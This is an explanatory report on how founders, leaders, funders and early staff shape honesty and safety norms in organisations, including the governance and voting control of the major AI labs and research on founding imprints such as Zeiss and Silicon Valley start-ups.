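# How leaders, funders and early staff shape honesty and safety norms within organisations

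## What honesty and safety norms are, and why a few people can set them

An organisation's culture is the set of values and norms that its members share and expect of one another. It includes honesty norms, which concern telling the truth to colleagues, boards, funders, regulators and the public, even when it is damaging. It also includes safety norms, which concern how much weight members give to the risk of harm relative to speed, cost and output. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and industrial accident researchers have studied how such norms arise and why they last. Much of their work focuses on the influence of the few people who founded the organisation, run it, fund it or joined it early.

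Most research on safety norms comes from workplaces with physical hazards, such as mines, factories, hospitals and power plants, and research on companies that build AI is newer. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use disasters such as Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to argue that the safety of an AI system depends on the people, organisations and incentives around it as well as on the software. They think preconditions of disaster such as relentless rush work, weak internal controls and cultures of "no bad news" are already common in the information technology sector.

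### Norms and expectations

A norm is an unwritten rule of conduct that people follow because they see others follow it and expect a reaction if they break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In this account, people prefer to follow a norm provided that they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a common habit but not a norm in this sense, since people would do it whatever they expected of others.

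So a norm can differ from what the members of a group privately believe. The encyclopedia describes a group of landlords who all told a researcher they were willing to rent to unmarried couples, but guessed that only half of other landlords were. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Similarly, a team might have a norm against warning about faults even if every engineer on it would welcome a warning, because each thinks the others would resent it.

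Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, explain why people who dislike a norm may still punish others for breaking it. People in an organisation prefer colleagues who share their beliefs. They cannot see beliefs, so they judge by conduct, which gives everyone a reason to act as if they held the common view. Punishing a rule-breaker is one visible way to do this, so someone who privately doubts that view may join in to look like a believer.

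The argument is theoretical, and the two economists offer it as only one of several explanations for how norms arise. Still, it predicts that such norms should be more common in organisations that people badly want to belong to, and for conduct that is not very demanding. If that is right, a prestigious company will have strong norms, whether good or bad, and social pressure will sustain polite silence more easily than the more demanding act of stopping a launch. The model also helps to explain why cultures sometimes change suddenly. Where many members are only conforming, fewer people agree with the norm than appear to, and one respected person's open dissent may be enough for the doubters to discover how many others share their doubts.

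### Stated values and practised norms

Suppose a test engineer at a rocket company finds a fault the day before a launch. The founders wrote in the staff handbook that safety comes first and that anyone may call a halt. But the engineer remembers that the last colleague to call a halt lost their place on the next project, and that the manager who launched with a fault report still open is now a vice-president. The handbook rule is a stated value, while the practised norm is to keep quiet, which the engineer can work out even though nobody has said it.

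The distinction is familiar to people who run companies. Graham, Grennan and colleagues (2022) drew it in *Corporate culture*, when they surveyed 1,348 North American executives. They found that 92% believed a better culture would raise their firm's value, and 84% believed their own company's culture needed to improve. The second figure is striking because executives have reason to think well of what they have built, but it does not show how many of them had honesty or safety in mind.

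Researchers call what the engineer has learned about safety the "safety climate", meaning employees' shared perception of how much priority safety really has. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, distinguish it from personal attitudes and safety culture, which people often confuse with it. The engineer may care a great deal about safety and still perceive, correctly, that the company does not. Safety culture is the deeper assumptions and values that guide behaviour, and climate is roughly how that culture appears on the surface at a given moment. Climate can also differ between teams, so one company may have a careful test department and a careless sales department.

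Safety's priority is relative to other goals, such as meeting deadlines. Almost no company says that safety doesn't matter, and on most days nobody has to choose between safety and anything else, so employees learn the real ranking when a safety check conflicts with a deadline. *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* (Mazzetti, Valente and colleagues, 2020) describes how staff infer this ranking from what the organisation expects, rewards and supports. If they conclude that output comes before safety, they apply the same ranking in their own work.

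Honesty norms have the same structure and also vary in how much they require. Some organisations forbid false statements but allow staff to leave a misleading impression uncorrected. Others expect staff to volunteer bad news to whoever needs it. A company can follow the weaker norm for years while its board doesn't know what is happening inside the company.

### Why rules leave room for powerful people

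Even a careful founder cannot replace unwritten rules by writing everything down, because contracts and procedures cover only the situations that somebody foresaw and thought worth describing. The economist David Kreps argued in a 1990 chapter on corporate culture that economic theory could not fully explain the subject until it had a framework for unforeseen events. In his account, culture gives people a general principle that they can apply in situations the contract does not cover, and that lets them predict how others will apply it.

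In the invented case, the launch procedure may list forty faults that require a halt, but the engineer has found a fault that is missing from the list or only arguably on it. Rules on honesty have even wider gaps, because no contract can list every situation in which silence would mislead a board. So the engineer has to guess how other people will react, and the best guide is what those with power over careers and money did last time.

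A few people can set a norm for hundreds because norms rest on expectations, and people form expectations from the cases they see or hear about. Far more people hear about a chief executive's conduct than about a junior accountant's. A chief executive also decides whom to promote and dismiss, and so can make people's expectations about what will be rewarded or punished come true.

Some other groups may count for more than their numbers suggest:

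- Founders choose the first colleagues and settle the first disputes, when there is no precedent to follow, and Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Set in Stone*, trace most of the variation in firms' cultures to imprints from around the time of founding.
- Funders, meaning anyone whose money the organisation depends on, whether donor, venture investor, corporate partner or shareholder, can withhold the next payment, which gives leaders a reason to please them and sometimes a reason to hide bad news from them.
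- Early staff, the people hired while the organisation is small enough for each of them to affect how it works, are the ones whom later arrivals copy, and they often become the managers who do the hiring.
- Large-share employees own enough of the company for its value to matter greatly to them, or for their view to matter to it, so they may have a fortune riding on a launch and may also be the only staff who can safely object to it.

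One person can belong to several of these groups at once, as a founder does who is also chief executive and the largest shareholder.

### Selection and socialisation

A culture can outlast all the people who began it. It persists through selection, in which people who fit the culture join and stay while others stay away or leave, and through socialisation, in which the culture changes the people who join.

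Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, built a mathematical model in which shared beliefs come from both selection and shared experience. Firms screen for applicants who think as they do, and applicants seek out firms they agree with. Once hired, people learn from shared experience, which the manager influences. Shared beliefs often develop without anyone intending them. A manager with strong beliefs has more effect on what employees come to believe, and the shared beliefs are stronger among more important employees. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Van den Steen argues that when results depend on good decisions, people like to work with those who share their assumptions, because they trust such colleagues to "do the right thing".

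*Matching People and Organizations* (1991) followed the early careers of 171 new auditors at eight large US accounting firms and compared each recruit's values with the firm's. Recruits whose values matched their firm's adjusted more quickly and were more satisfied with the job. Satisfied people tend to stay, so a match at hiring can shape the workforce for years.

In their review of earlier models, Li and Van den Steen report that shared beliefs lead to more delegation, less monitoring and faster coordination, but also to less experimentation and less information gathering. This is a serious drawback for a safety norm, because people who all believe a design is sound have little reason to test it again and less reason to check each other's work.

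How to change a norm depends on which of the two routes has kept it in place. If the rocket company's engineers are silent because the outspoken ones have resigned, new training will do little, and the company needs to hire different people or keep the ones it has been losing. If the engineers arrived outspoken and learned to be silent, new recruits will learn to be silent within a year too. In practice the routes reinforce each other, because people who cannot stand a norm of silence leave.

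### Which came first, the leader or the culture

In 2002 the American telecommunications company WorldCom collapsed in an accounting fraud. The committee that investigated it wrote that Bernard Ebbers, the founder and chief executive, "was the source of the culture, as well as much of the pressure" behind the fraud. d'Adda, Darai and Weber (2014), in *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?*, cite the case as typical of how people explain corporate dishonesty, but point out that there was little direct evidence that leaders affect ethical conduct in general. When a corrupt firm has an unethical chief executive, the leader may have corrupted the firm, or the firm may already have been corrupt and chosen a leader to suit it.

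This problem affects nearly all the evidence on how leaders shape norms. A comparison of firms may find dishonest leaders and dishonest staff together without showing whether the leaders made the staff dishonest or a dishonest culture appointed the leaders. Something else, such as a market in which every competitor cheats, may also have produced both. Founders are a partial exception, because no existing culture appointed them. But a founder's staff may have joined because they already shared the founder's attitude to the truth, in which case the founder attracted dishonest people but did not make anyone dishonest.

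Surveys do not solve this problem. In a common kind of study, employees rate how ethical their leader is and how ethically people in the firm behave, and the two ratings are correlated. As d'Adda and colleagues note, the same bias may affect both ratings. Someone who is happy at work may rate both the boss and colleagues highly without knowing much about how either behaves.

Van den Steen shows that strong culture and good performance may be linked because success produces shared beliefs, rather than because culture improves performance. Similarly, workers who have seen no accidents for ten years may conclude that management puts safety first, when the company has just been lucky.

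Researchers can deal with the problem of selection in two main ways. They can randomly assign leaders in a laboratory, as d'Adda, Darai and Weber did, but this leaves out most of the complexity of a real company. Or they can look for natural experiments, in which an outside event or an arbitrary rule decides who gets which leader or which treatment. Santoni and Sieweke found 87 leadership studies that used designs of this kind. Only some leadership research uses either method, and a plain correlation between leaders and norms deserves much less weight than a result from either one.

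### How researchers measure culture

Most studies of safety climate use questionnaires. Mazzetti and colleagues gave 278 construction workers in northern Italy six statements to rate from one to five, including "Workers and management work together to ensure the safest possible conditions." Such surveys are cheap and reach people at every level. But there is no agreed questionnaire, and Griffin and Curcuruto report that earlier reviews counted more than fifty variables in use. Many surveys mix questions about what workers perceive with questions about their own attitudes, and those that ask only about perceptions have tended to predict accidents better. Staff who are afraid to speak up may also be afraid to answer truthfully, which is a particular problem for surveys about honesty.

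Employees can review their company on public websites such as Glassdoor without going through its own channels. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Measuring Culture in Leading Companies* uses the free text of these reviews, on the grounds that the star ratings reveal little about a company's culture. But the reviewers are self-selected and few. An average company has reviews equal in number to about 3 to 4% of its staff, according to CommPRO's *3 Takeaways from MIT SMR/Glassdoor Culture 500 Report*. A reviewer in the sales office may also not know about a fault that six engineers are keeping secret.

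Other researchers analyse what executives say to investors. In *Measuring Corporate Culture Using Machine Learning*, Li, Mai and colleagues (2021) studied 209,480 transcripts of earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results. They used software that learns which words appear in similar contexts to build a dictionary for five values, including integrity. They then used it to score companies for every year from 2001 to 2018, on a far larger scale than any survey. The scores probably lie closer to stated values than to practised norms, because the speakers are executives with a share price to protect, and they can talk fluently about integrity even while deceiving investors.

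*Dissecting Corporate Culture Using Generative AI*, a later paper by Li, Mai and colleagues, compared analysts' reports, call transcripts and employee reviews, and found that the assessments of culture by the groups behind these sources differed in line with their roles and economic incentives.

Records of injuries, fines and proven misconduct are useful because they concern events rather than opinions. But they leave out whatever nobody caught, and most dishonesty is meant to escape notice. They are also a poor guide to rare disasters, since a company can take a serious risk many times before anything goes wrong. Injury records also depend on the norms they are supposed to measure. A plant where workers report every cut and bruise will look more dangerous in its records than one where workers have learned to hide their injuries.

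## Working out who holds the influence

An organisation chart is only a starting point because it just shows who reports to whom. At the invented rocket company, it would show the engineer's manager and the vice-president above them, but not the investor whose next payment depends on the launch date, the retired founder who still elects the board, or the propulsion specialist whom nobody dares to overrule. Because norms rest on expectations, anyone mapping influence is looking for the people who can change what staff expect to happen to them. Some reward and punish staff directly. Others have influence because the managers who do so are afraid of upsetting them.

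Influence comes from at least seven sources: votes, ownership, scarce skills, personal standing, control of money and computing power, the right to appoint directors, and the power to hire, promote and dismiss staff.

### Votes and board seats

Shareholders' votes matter mainly because they elect directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. A listed US company has to name its largest shareholders and disclose the votes attached to each class of share, first in its prospectus and then in the proxy statement before each annual meeting. At a private company, an investor or senior employee can ask for the charter and the list of shareholders. The relevant figure is each holder's percentage of the votes, which can be very different from their percentage of the shares.

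Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 12 of them, with ten votes each, and the other 88 carry one vote each. The founder then has 120 of 208 votes, or 57.7%. If the company raises money by issuing 30 new one-vote shares to other investors, the founder owns 12 of 130 shares, or 9.2%, but still has 120 of 238 votes, or 50.4%. The founder can still outvote everyone else combined, though someone who checked only ownership would take the founder for a minor shareholder.

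More generally, if a founder owns a fraction *f* of the shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder has a majority when *kf* is greater than 1 − *f*, or equivalently when *f* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, the threshold is one-eleventh, or about 9.1%. In the example, the founder would drop to exactly half the votes once the company had issued 32 new shares. Selling shares can end control much sooner, because at many companies a ten-vote share becomes a one-vote share when its owner sells it. If the founder had instead sold three of the original 12 shares, they would have 90 votes and everyone else would have 91.

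Such arrangements have become common. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 41% of companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

A majority of votes can be a misleading sign of who holds influence. Shareholders vote rarely, and a founder with 50.4% of the votes may have promised investors a veto over certain decisions. Some shareholders also have a right to appoint directors regardless of how many votes they hold. The company's charter and shareholder agreements should set out any such right. In a nonprofit, the bylaws should show who appoints directors, and they often let the board choose its own successors. The power to appoint directors does not guarantee control over what they do. Directors owe duties to the organisation,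 may disagree with whoever chose them, and often know only what managers have told them.

### Money, jobs and reputation

The people who control an organisation's money are those who could leave it unable to pay its staff within a year. Accounts, grant agreements and loan contracts usually show who they are. At an AI lab, contracts for computing power matter as much, since the lab cannot train a model without it. Inside the organisation, whoever divides up the budget and computing power can deprive a safety team of the resources it needs without dismissing anyone.

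A large payment does not always give the funder the upper hand. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, but *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter ending in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft would therefore hurt itself badly if it drove OpenAI out of business.

Job descriptions state who officially hires, promotes and dismisses people. A better method is to list the last ten promotions and the last ten departures and ask who really decided each one. A manager may sign the letters while a founder quietly vetoes candidates. If nobody has dared to dissent, the record will show no dismissals for dissent, which can make a leader look more tolerant than they are.

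Ownership can carry votes, and it also shows who stands to gain or lose from a decision. Listed companies disclose the stakes of their directors and largest shareholders, but ordinary employees' stakes are seldom public. Ownership alone is a poor guide to power. Few people have more say over what OpenAI does than Sam Altman, its chief executive, yet he took no shares when the company restructured in 2025, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

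To identify influence that comes from scarce skill, it helps to ask what work would stop if a particular person left tomorrow, and how long it would take to replace them. A generous counter-offer to someone planning to leave suggests that they are hard to replace. However, an irreplaceable person may take no interest in how the organisation behaves, and then their skill has little effect on its norms.

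Personal standing is the hardest source of influence to see from outside. Insiders can ask whom colleagues consult before they raise an awkward matter, and whose opinion tends to settle arguments. These are often not the people who talk most in meetings or post most online. Sometimes standing becomes obvious only in a crisis, as it did in 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned.

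One way to check the finished map is to take three past decisions in which honesty or safety would have cost the organisation money, write down what each person wanted, and see who got their way. Decisions that everyone agreed on are no use for this. If someone with little apparent influence keeps getting their way, something is missing from the map.

### Who controls the main AI labs

The leading AI labs differ in whether anyone can overrule the person in charge. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a separate body can choose most or all of the directors. At Meta and xAI, the man who runs the company also has most of the votes.

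#### OpenAI

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI Group builds and sells the models. The Foundation's safety and security committee oversees safety practices at both organisations. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by critics of the restructuring, adds that the Foundation can halt the release of a model, and that it has the sole right to appoint the company's directors but not the sole right to remove them.

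On paper, the Foundation is in charge, but when the structure took effect in October 2025, the two boards had almost the same members. Every Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except for Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI said that a second director would leave the company's board within a year. A Foundation board that wanted to replace the company's directors would mostly be replacing its own members.

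The usually quoted ownership figures date from the same restructuring: 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for other investors and current and former employees. OpenAI has since raised $122 billion in March 2026, in a round that included Nvidia and Amazon, and a further $11 billion in November, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. New shares normally reduce existing holders' percentages, so the Foundation's 26% is probably too high by now. Microsoft's accounts still listed its stake as about 27% at the end of March, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026).

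The Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors even if its percentage stake shrank, because that right comes from special voting rights. But it does have a large financial interest in the company's success. A tax filing valued its shares and rights to further shares at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

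Outside funders have power over OpenAI whatever their voting rights, because the company needs their money. Deutscher cites a July 2026 report that OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, and writes that it plans to list on the stock market in 2027. Until then, it has to keep persuading private investors to fund those commitments.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic listed in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It has five classes of share, two of which contain only one share each. Those two shares pay nothing but together carry most of the power.

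The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust generally have the authority to elect and remove a majority of the company's board, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They are meant to be independent experts with no financial interest in Anthropic. In October 2026, four of the five trustee seats were filled, and the trustees included Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

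The seven co-founders hold the other through a company they own together. It carries 50.1% of the votes on almost all other shareholder decisions, including the election of the remaining directors. Of the co-founders, Dario Amodei is also chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board.

Members of the public can buy only Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes. Amazon and Google mainly matter as business partners and sources of money, because their shares generally carry no vote. Employees other than the co-founders get a class of shares that carries a vote on only a few matters.

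This gives the founders more secure control than the ten-vote shares in the worked example. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2%. A founder with ten-vote shares would lose control well before that, when their stake fell to one-eleventh. Anthropic's founders would still have 50.1% of the votes, however many shares they gave away or the company issued.

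This power has two limits. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among the Class A votes. The power also lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

Who holds influence depends partly on when a right takes effect. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the trustees could at first elect only one of Anthropic's five directors, rising to two and eventually three. In 2023, they could not yet elect a majority of the board. They now have that power, but they depend on others for information about what happens inside the company, and they do not manage its staff.

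#### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders, because it is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has great personal standing as a Nobel laureate, but Alphabet controls the budget and the chips. In 2025 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, although neither is its chief executive. An account of who holds influence over DeepMind should therefore include the people at Alphabet who could overrule its managers.

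Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chief executive and chair, and in 2025 he had about 60% of the votes with less than 15% of the shares. The other shareholders cannot elect or remove a director against his wishes, so a director who disagrees with him has to rely on persuasion.

xAI no longer stands alone. It belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which listed in June 2026. Musk has 84% of the votes at SpaceX and 20% at Tesla, the car maker he also runs, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The two companies' boards formed special committees in October to explore a merger, as Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, reports. Parekh estimates that Musk would have about 74% of the votes in the combined company if the SpaceX shares with extra votes kept them. Legal experts quoted in The Business Times' *Elon Musk’s next move may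 be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026) thought that shareholders who objected to a merger could do little about it. For xAI's staff, Musk's own conduct is therefore likely to be the best guide to what the company will reward.

### The bargaining power of top researchers

These voting arrangements give little power to the people who build the models, whose influence comes from being hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's essay from early 2025, reports an AI expert's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had grown since. The essay put the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. Later that year, competition between labs pushed the largest packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026).

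Researchers can also leave more easily than staff at most young companies. Shares in a start-up normally give people a reason to stay, because they cannot sell them until the company lists or finds a buyer. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* describes how AI founders can now sell some of their shares early, and how almost any rival they join may also make them rich. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines, went back to OpenAI about a year after Thinking Machines raised $2 billion. If even founders move, a chief executive has to take a researcher's threat to resign seriously.

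In 2026 researchers used this position to press for policy changes. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter asking the US government to support an international effort on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his criticism. Curi also reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

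OpenAI staff told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson said the company has a lot of internal debate and that this is good, but that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly capabilities are advancing. Other people close to the companies said that as the public turned against AI and some regulation came to look inevitable, executives decided they would do better to shape the rules than to fight them.

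These accounts are hard to choose between because capabilities, public hostility and staff pressure all grew at the same time. The people giving them also have a stake in them, since staff may like to think they changed the company's position, and executives have good reason not to teach staff that pressure works. Brockman's decision to cancel a political donation is the best evidence for the researchers' account, because advances in technology do not obviously explain it, though bad publicity might. The state bills fit all three explanations about equally well.

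An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation to keep the best researchers. If so, researchers may affect policy without making threats, because executives will try to avoid decisions that would drive researchers away. This influence leaves little trace in a company's records, and an outsider could easily mistake it for the executives' own convictions.

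Researchers' power has limits, though. The Brookings essay points out that leaders control training budgets, which can run to billions of dollars, and that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model they consider too risky. Some people have resigned after finding they could not change their company's direction, and others with similar ideas have replaced them. Acting together helps, but it takes effort and risks angering their employer. Researchers may not stay scarce either. Axios suggests that some AI founders are cashing in early because they worry that AI will threaten their own jobs.

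Scarce researchers don't always want more caution, either. The essay argues that employees may care more than executives about the risks of AI, partly because changing their minds would hurt their pride less. That is plausible, but the researchers who sign letters feel strongly, and their views may not be typical. A researcher whom several labs are trying to hire can also use their bargaining power to demand more chips, fewer checks or a faster release.

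## Setting norms when the organisation is founded

An organisation's first disputes matter more than later ones, because staff have no precedent to go by. At a hypothetical rocket company, for example, staff would learn much more from the founder's reaction the first time an engineer reports a fault than the hundredth time.

A founding imprint is a feature that an organisation takes on when it is founded and keeps after conditions and people have changed. The idea goes back to a 1965 essay by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who noticed that industries still reflected the period in which they first formed. In the mid-twentieth century, industries that predated factories still had many self-employed people and few clerks, while younger ones had large administrative staffs. Stinchcombe thought an old form might last because it still worked best, because tradition and vested interests protected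 it, or because no competitor forced a change.

In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting more precisely as a process in which an organisation goes through a short period of unusual openness to influence, takes on features that reflect its surroundings at the time, and keeps them when those surroundings change. The founding period is sensitive because there are no routines to defend and each early decision narrows the options for the next. But Marquis and Tilcsik argue that sensitive periods can return, for instance during a crisis or a change of technology, and that new imprints often add to old ones without erasing them.

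An imprint can also survive in name while its purpose changes. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, studied a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. Ordinary members kept the founders' imprint alive while new leaders partly reshaped it, and both its form and its purpose changed. So staff repeating a founder's safety slogan twenty years later is weak evidence that the slogan still affects what they do.

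### How two men shaped Zeiss

*Mechanisms of organizational imprinting* (Becker, 2025) uses company archives to trace how imprints formed and lasted at Zeiss, the German maker of optical instruments, from its founding in 1846 until 1990. Carl Zeiss, who started the firm as a workshop in Jena, insisted on extreme precision. He also wanted to design microscopes by calculation instead of trial and error, though nobody yet knew how. Ernst Abbe, a physicist who joined him in 1866, worked out the theory by 1872 and took over the firm when Zeiss died in 1888.

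Becker identifies four means by which they made these two ideas last:

- Early decisions. Zeiss's first employee, August Löber, shared his passion for precision, and Abbe later credited Löber with teaching all the firm's optical workers, directly or indirectly. As the firm grew, Abbe created specialist jobs and then whole offices for calculation and technical drawing.
- Teaching. Abbe questioned one new employee, Max Fischer, for two hours a day for two years about everything he did, down to single letters. Abbe stopped abruptly once he was convinced that Fischer would handle business as he wanted.
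- Role modelling. Later managers copied Abbe's habit of combining research, manufacturing and business in one job.
- Written rules. In 1891 Abbe transferred the firm to a foundation, whose statutes ran to 122 paragraphs. They required at least one scientist on the management board and barred the firm from businesses without a close link to science.

Abbe wrote the statutes after about two decades of designing products this way. He explained that they were meant to formalise and specify what the firm already did. Staff could therefore compare the rules with conduct they had seen.

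On a round of his workshop in about 1885, Carl Zeiss found some microscope stands that fell short of his standard. He had the worker carry them to the anvil, smashed them one by one with a hammer, and told the worker that they were done with each other. The story made the norm on precision clear to those who heard it. But such a harsh method is risky for a founder who cares about safety, because it could also teach workers to hide their mistakes.

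The Second World War tested the imprint. Zeiss lost its patent documents, its technical drawings and many of its employees. The US Army took 77 of the most important staff west, where they started a second Zeiss firm, while the original ended up in East Germany. Both firms set up calculation and drawing offices again. Four decades after the split, they were still patenting in much the same fields (correlation 0.93), although one operated in a market economy and the other in a planned one. Legal obligation cannot fully explain this similarity, because the East German authorities had suspended the statutes in 1948.

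Becker chose Zeiss because its features had lasted unusually well, so the case shows how an imprint can survive but not how often this happens. Precision also had support that honesty and safety norms often lack, because customers could see it and pay for it. They can rarely see whether a board has heard bad news.

### The Stanford study of start-ups

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies followed a larger group of firms, starting much closer to their founding. It covered technology companies in Silicon Valley that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees. The chief executives of 186 companies, 177 of which turned out to be independent, agreed to take part, and the researchers tracked the companies until June 2001. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) report in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* that interviewers asked a founder of each company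 whether they had started with a model of the organisation in mind, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present.

The answers differed on what keeps employees at the firm, how the firm selects them and how it controls their work. The researchers named five common combinations. The percentages below come from MIT Sloan's course slides, *Designing and Leading the Entrepreneurial Organization*.

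| Model | What keeps employees | Whom the firm hires | What controls the work | Founders | Chief executives when interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | People with exceptional potential | Professional standards | 9% | 6% |
| Commitment | Attachment to colleagues | People who fit in | Peers and culture | 13% | 12% |
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the right skills | Peers and culture | 32% | 25% |
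| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with the right skills | Formal procedures | 7% | 20% |
| Autocracy | Pay | People with the right skills | Direct supervision | 6% | 5% |
| Hybrid | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 33% | 32% |

Bureaucracy became more common, but the overall pattern otherwise changed little. Individual firms could still have switched models in opposite directions, leaving the totals similar. The sorting of firms into models is also rough. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* gives lower founder figures for all five models, with 46% of companies fitting none of them.

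*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), a study of the first 100 companies, provides better evidence of an imprint. The founder's model helped to predict which personnel policies a company later adopted, when it adopted them, and how soon it appointed a full-time personnel manager. One reason may be that employees learn what their employer expects more easily when its policies are consistent with each other. The paper also cites an argument by the economist Robert Frank that would extend this to honesty. He argues that employers will find it hard to earn the trust of suppliers and customers unless they are also trustworthy in how they treat other people, such as their own staff.

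Companies that changed their founder's model were three times more likely to fail, and their long-term stock valuations were nearly six times lower, according to Rigoglioso (2007), in a summary for Stanford's business school. Replacing the founder with an outside chief executive slowed growth in market value but did not noticeably raise the risk of failure. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found in *Labor Pains* that changing the model also increased staff turnover, as one would expect if people had joined because they liked the original model.

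These results are weaker than they look. The slides show only 12 failures by December 2000, so the estimate for failure probably rests on few cases, and the analysis of market value covers just 42 companies. Companies may also have changed their model because they were already in trouble. Rigoglioso reports that they often tightened control to cut costs, sometimes under pressure from investors during a cash shortage. Founders also described their original plans years later, when they knew how their companies had fared.

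The project measured survival, stock market listings and market value, not whether anyone told the truth or worked safely. Companies using the commitment model failed less often and listed faster, but the model relies on close ties and peer pressure, which could make it harder to report a friend's mistake. These founders also did little to plan for that problem. Benton Institute's *Yes, Silicon Valley, Sometimes You Need More Bureaucracy* notes that only 6.6% of the companies had the formal personnel management of an ordinary firm, and that many technology start-ups neglect channels for reporting misbehaviour.

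### How much of a firm's culture lasts

*Set in Stone* covers far more firms, but at a much later stage. Li and colleagues scored 6,917 US-listed companies from 2002 to 2021 on innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. They scored the question-and-answer part of earnings calls using the dictionary built by Li, Mai and colleagues, then added the five scores together.

Each year they sorted the firms into four groups by score and followed each group for ten years. Over that time, the average gap between the top and bottom groups shrank from 14.2 points to 8.1, so a little over half of it remained. Most of the narrowing came in the first few years, which suggests that some of the original gap was temporary.

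They then modelled the variation in scores at the 2,587 firms for which they had data on the chief executive. The model explained about three-quarters of the variation. Of that explained part, lasting differences between firms accounted for 86%, chief executives for 13% and years for 1%.

Even so, the split is hard to interpret. Most chief executives in the data ran only one firm, so the researchers could barely separate differences between chief executives from differences between firms. Firms explained 61% of all the variation when the researchers left chief executives out of the analysis, and chief executives explained 60% when they left firms out.

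To separate the firm's effect from the chief executive's, Li and colleagues studied 117 chief executives who had run more than one company, and the 122 companies involved. In this sample, the firm's share rose to 95% and the chief executive's fell to 1%. Chief executives do not seem to carry a culture from one company to the next. But the test only detects an effect that a chief executive has at every company they run. It would miss a leader who transformed one company and failed at another, and it can show little about founders who only ever run the company they started.

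#### Culture at listing

The researchers had no scores from the time of founding, so they used each firm's score in the year it listed on the stock market. Among 1,236 firms, a score one standard deviation higher at listing was associated with a later score 0.45 standard deviations higher. No other characteristic in the model was as strong a predictor of the later score.

In the simplest version of the analysis, the effect of the listing score after *t* years is 0.781 − 0.078 × ln(1 + *t*). The effect therefore falls from 0.78 in the year of listing to 0.59 ten years later, a loss of about a quarter. The paper calls the fading negligible because the effect would take more than 22,300 years to reach zero, but this is misleading because a logarithmic curve falls fastest at the start. The estimate of fading is also uncertain, and it is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for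 differences between industries.

The imprint fades more clearly after founders have left. When Li and colleagues removed the years in which a founder was still chief executive or a director, the listing score still predicted later culture. With all the controls included, the effect fell from 0.51 at listing to about 0.33 after ten years and 0.28 after twenty. An imprint can therefore last without its founder, though it probably fades less if the founder stays. The check is incomplete because a founder who has left the board may still control the votes.

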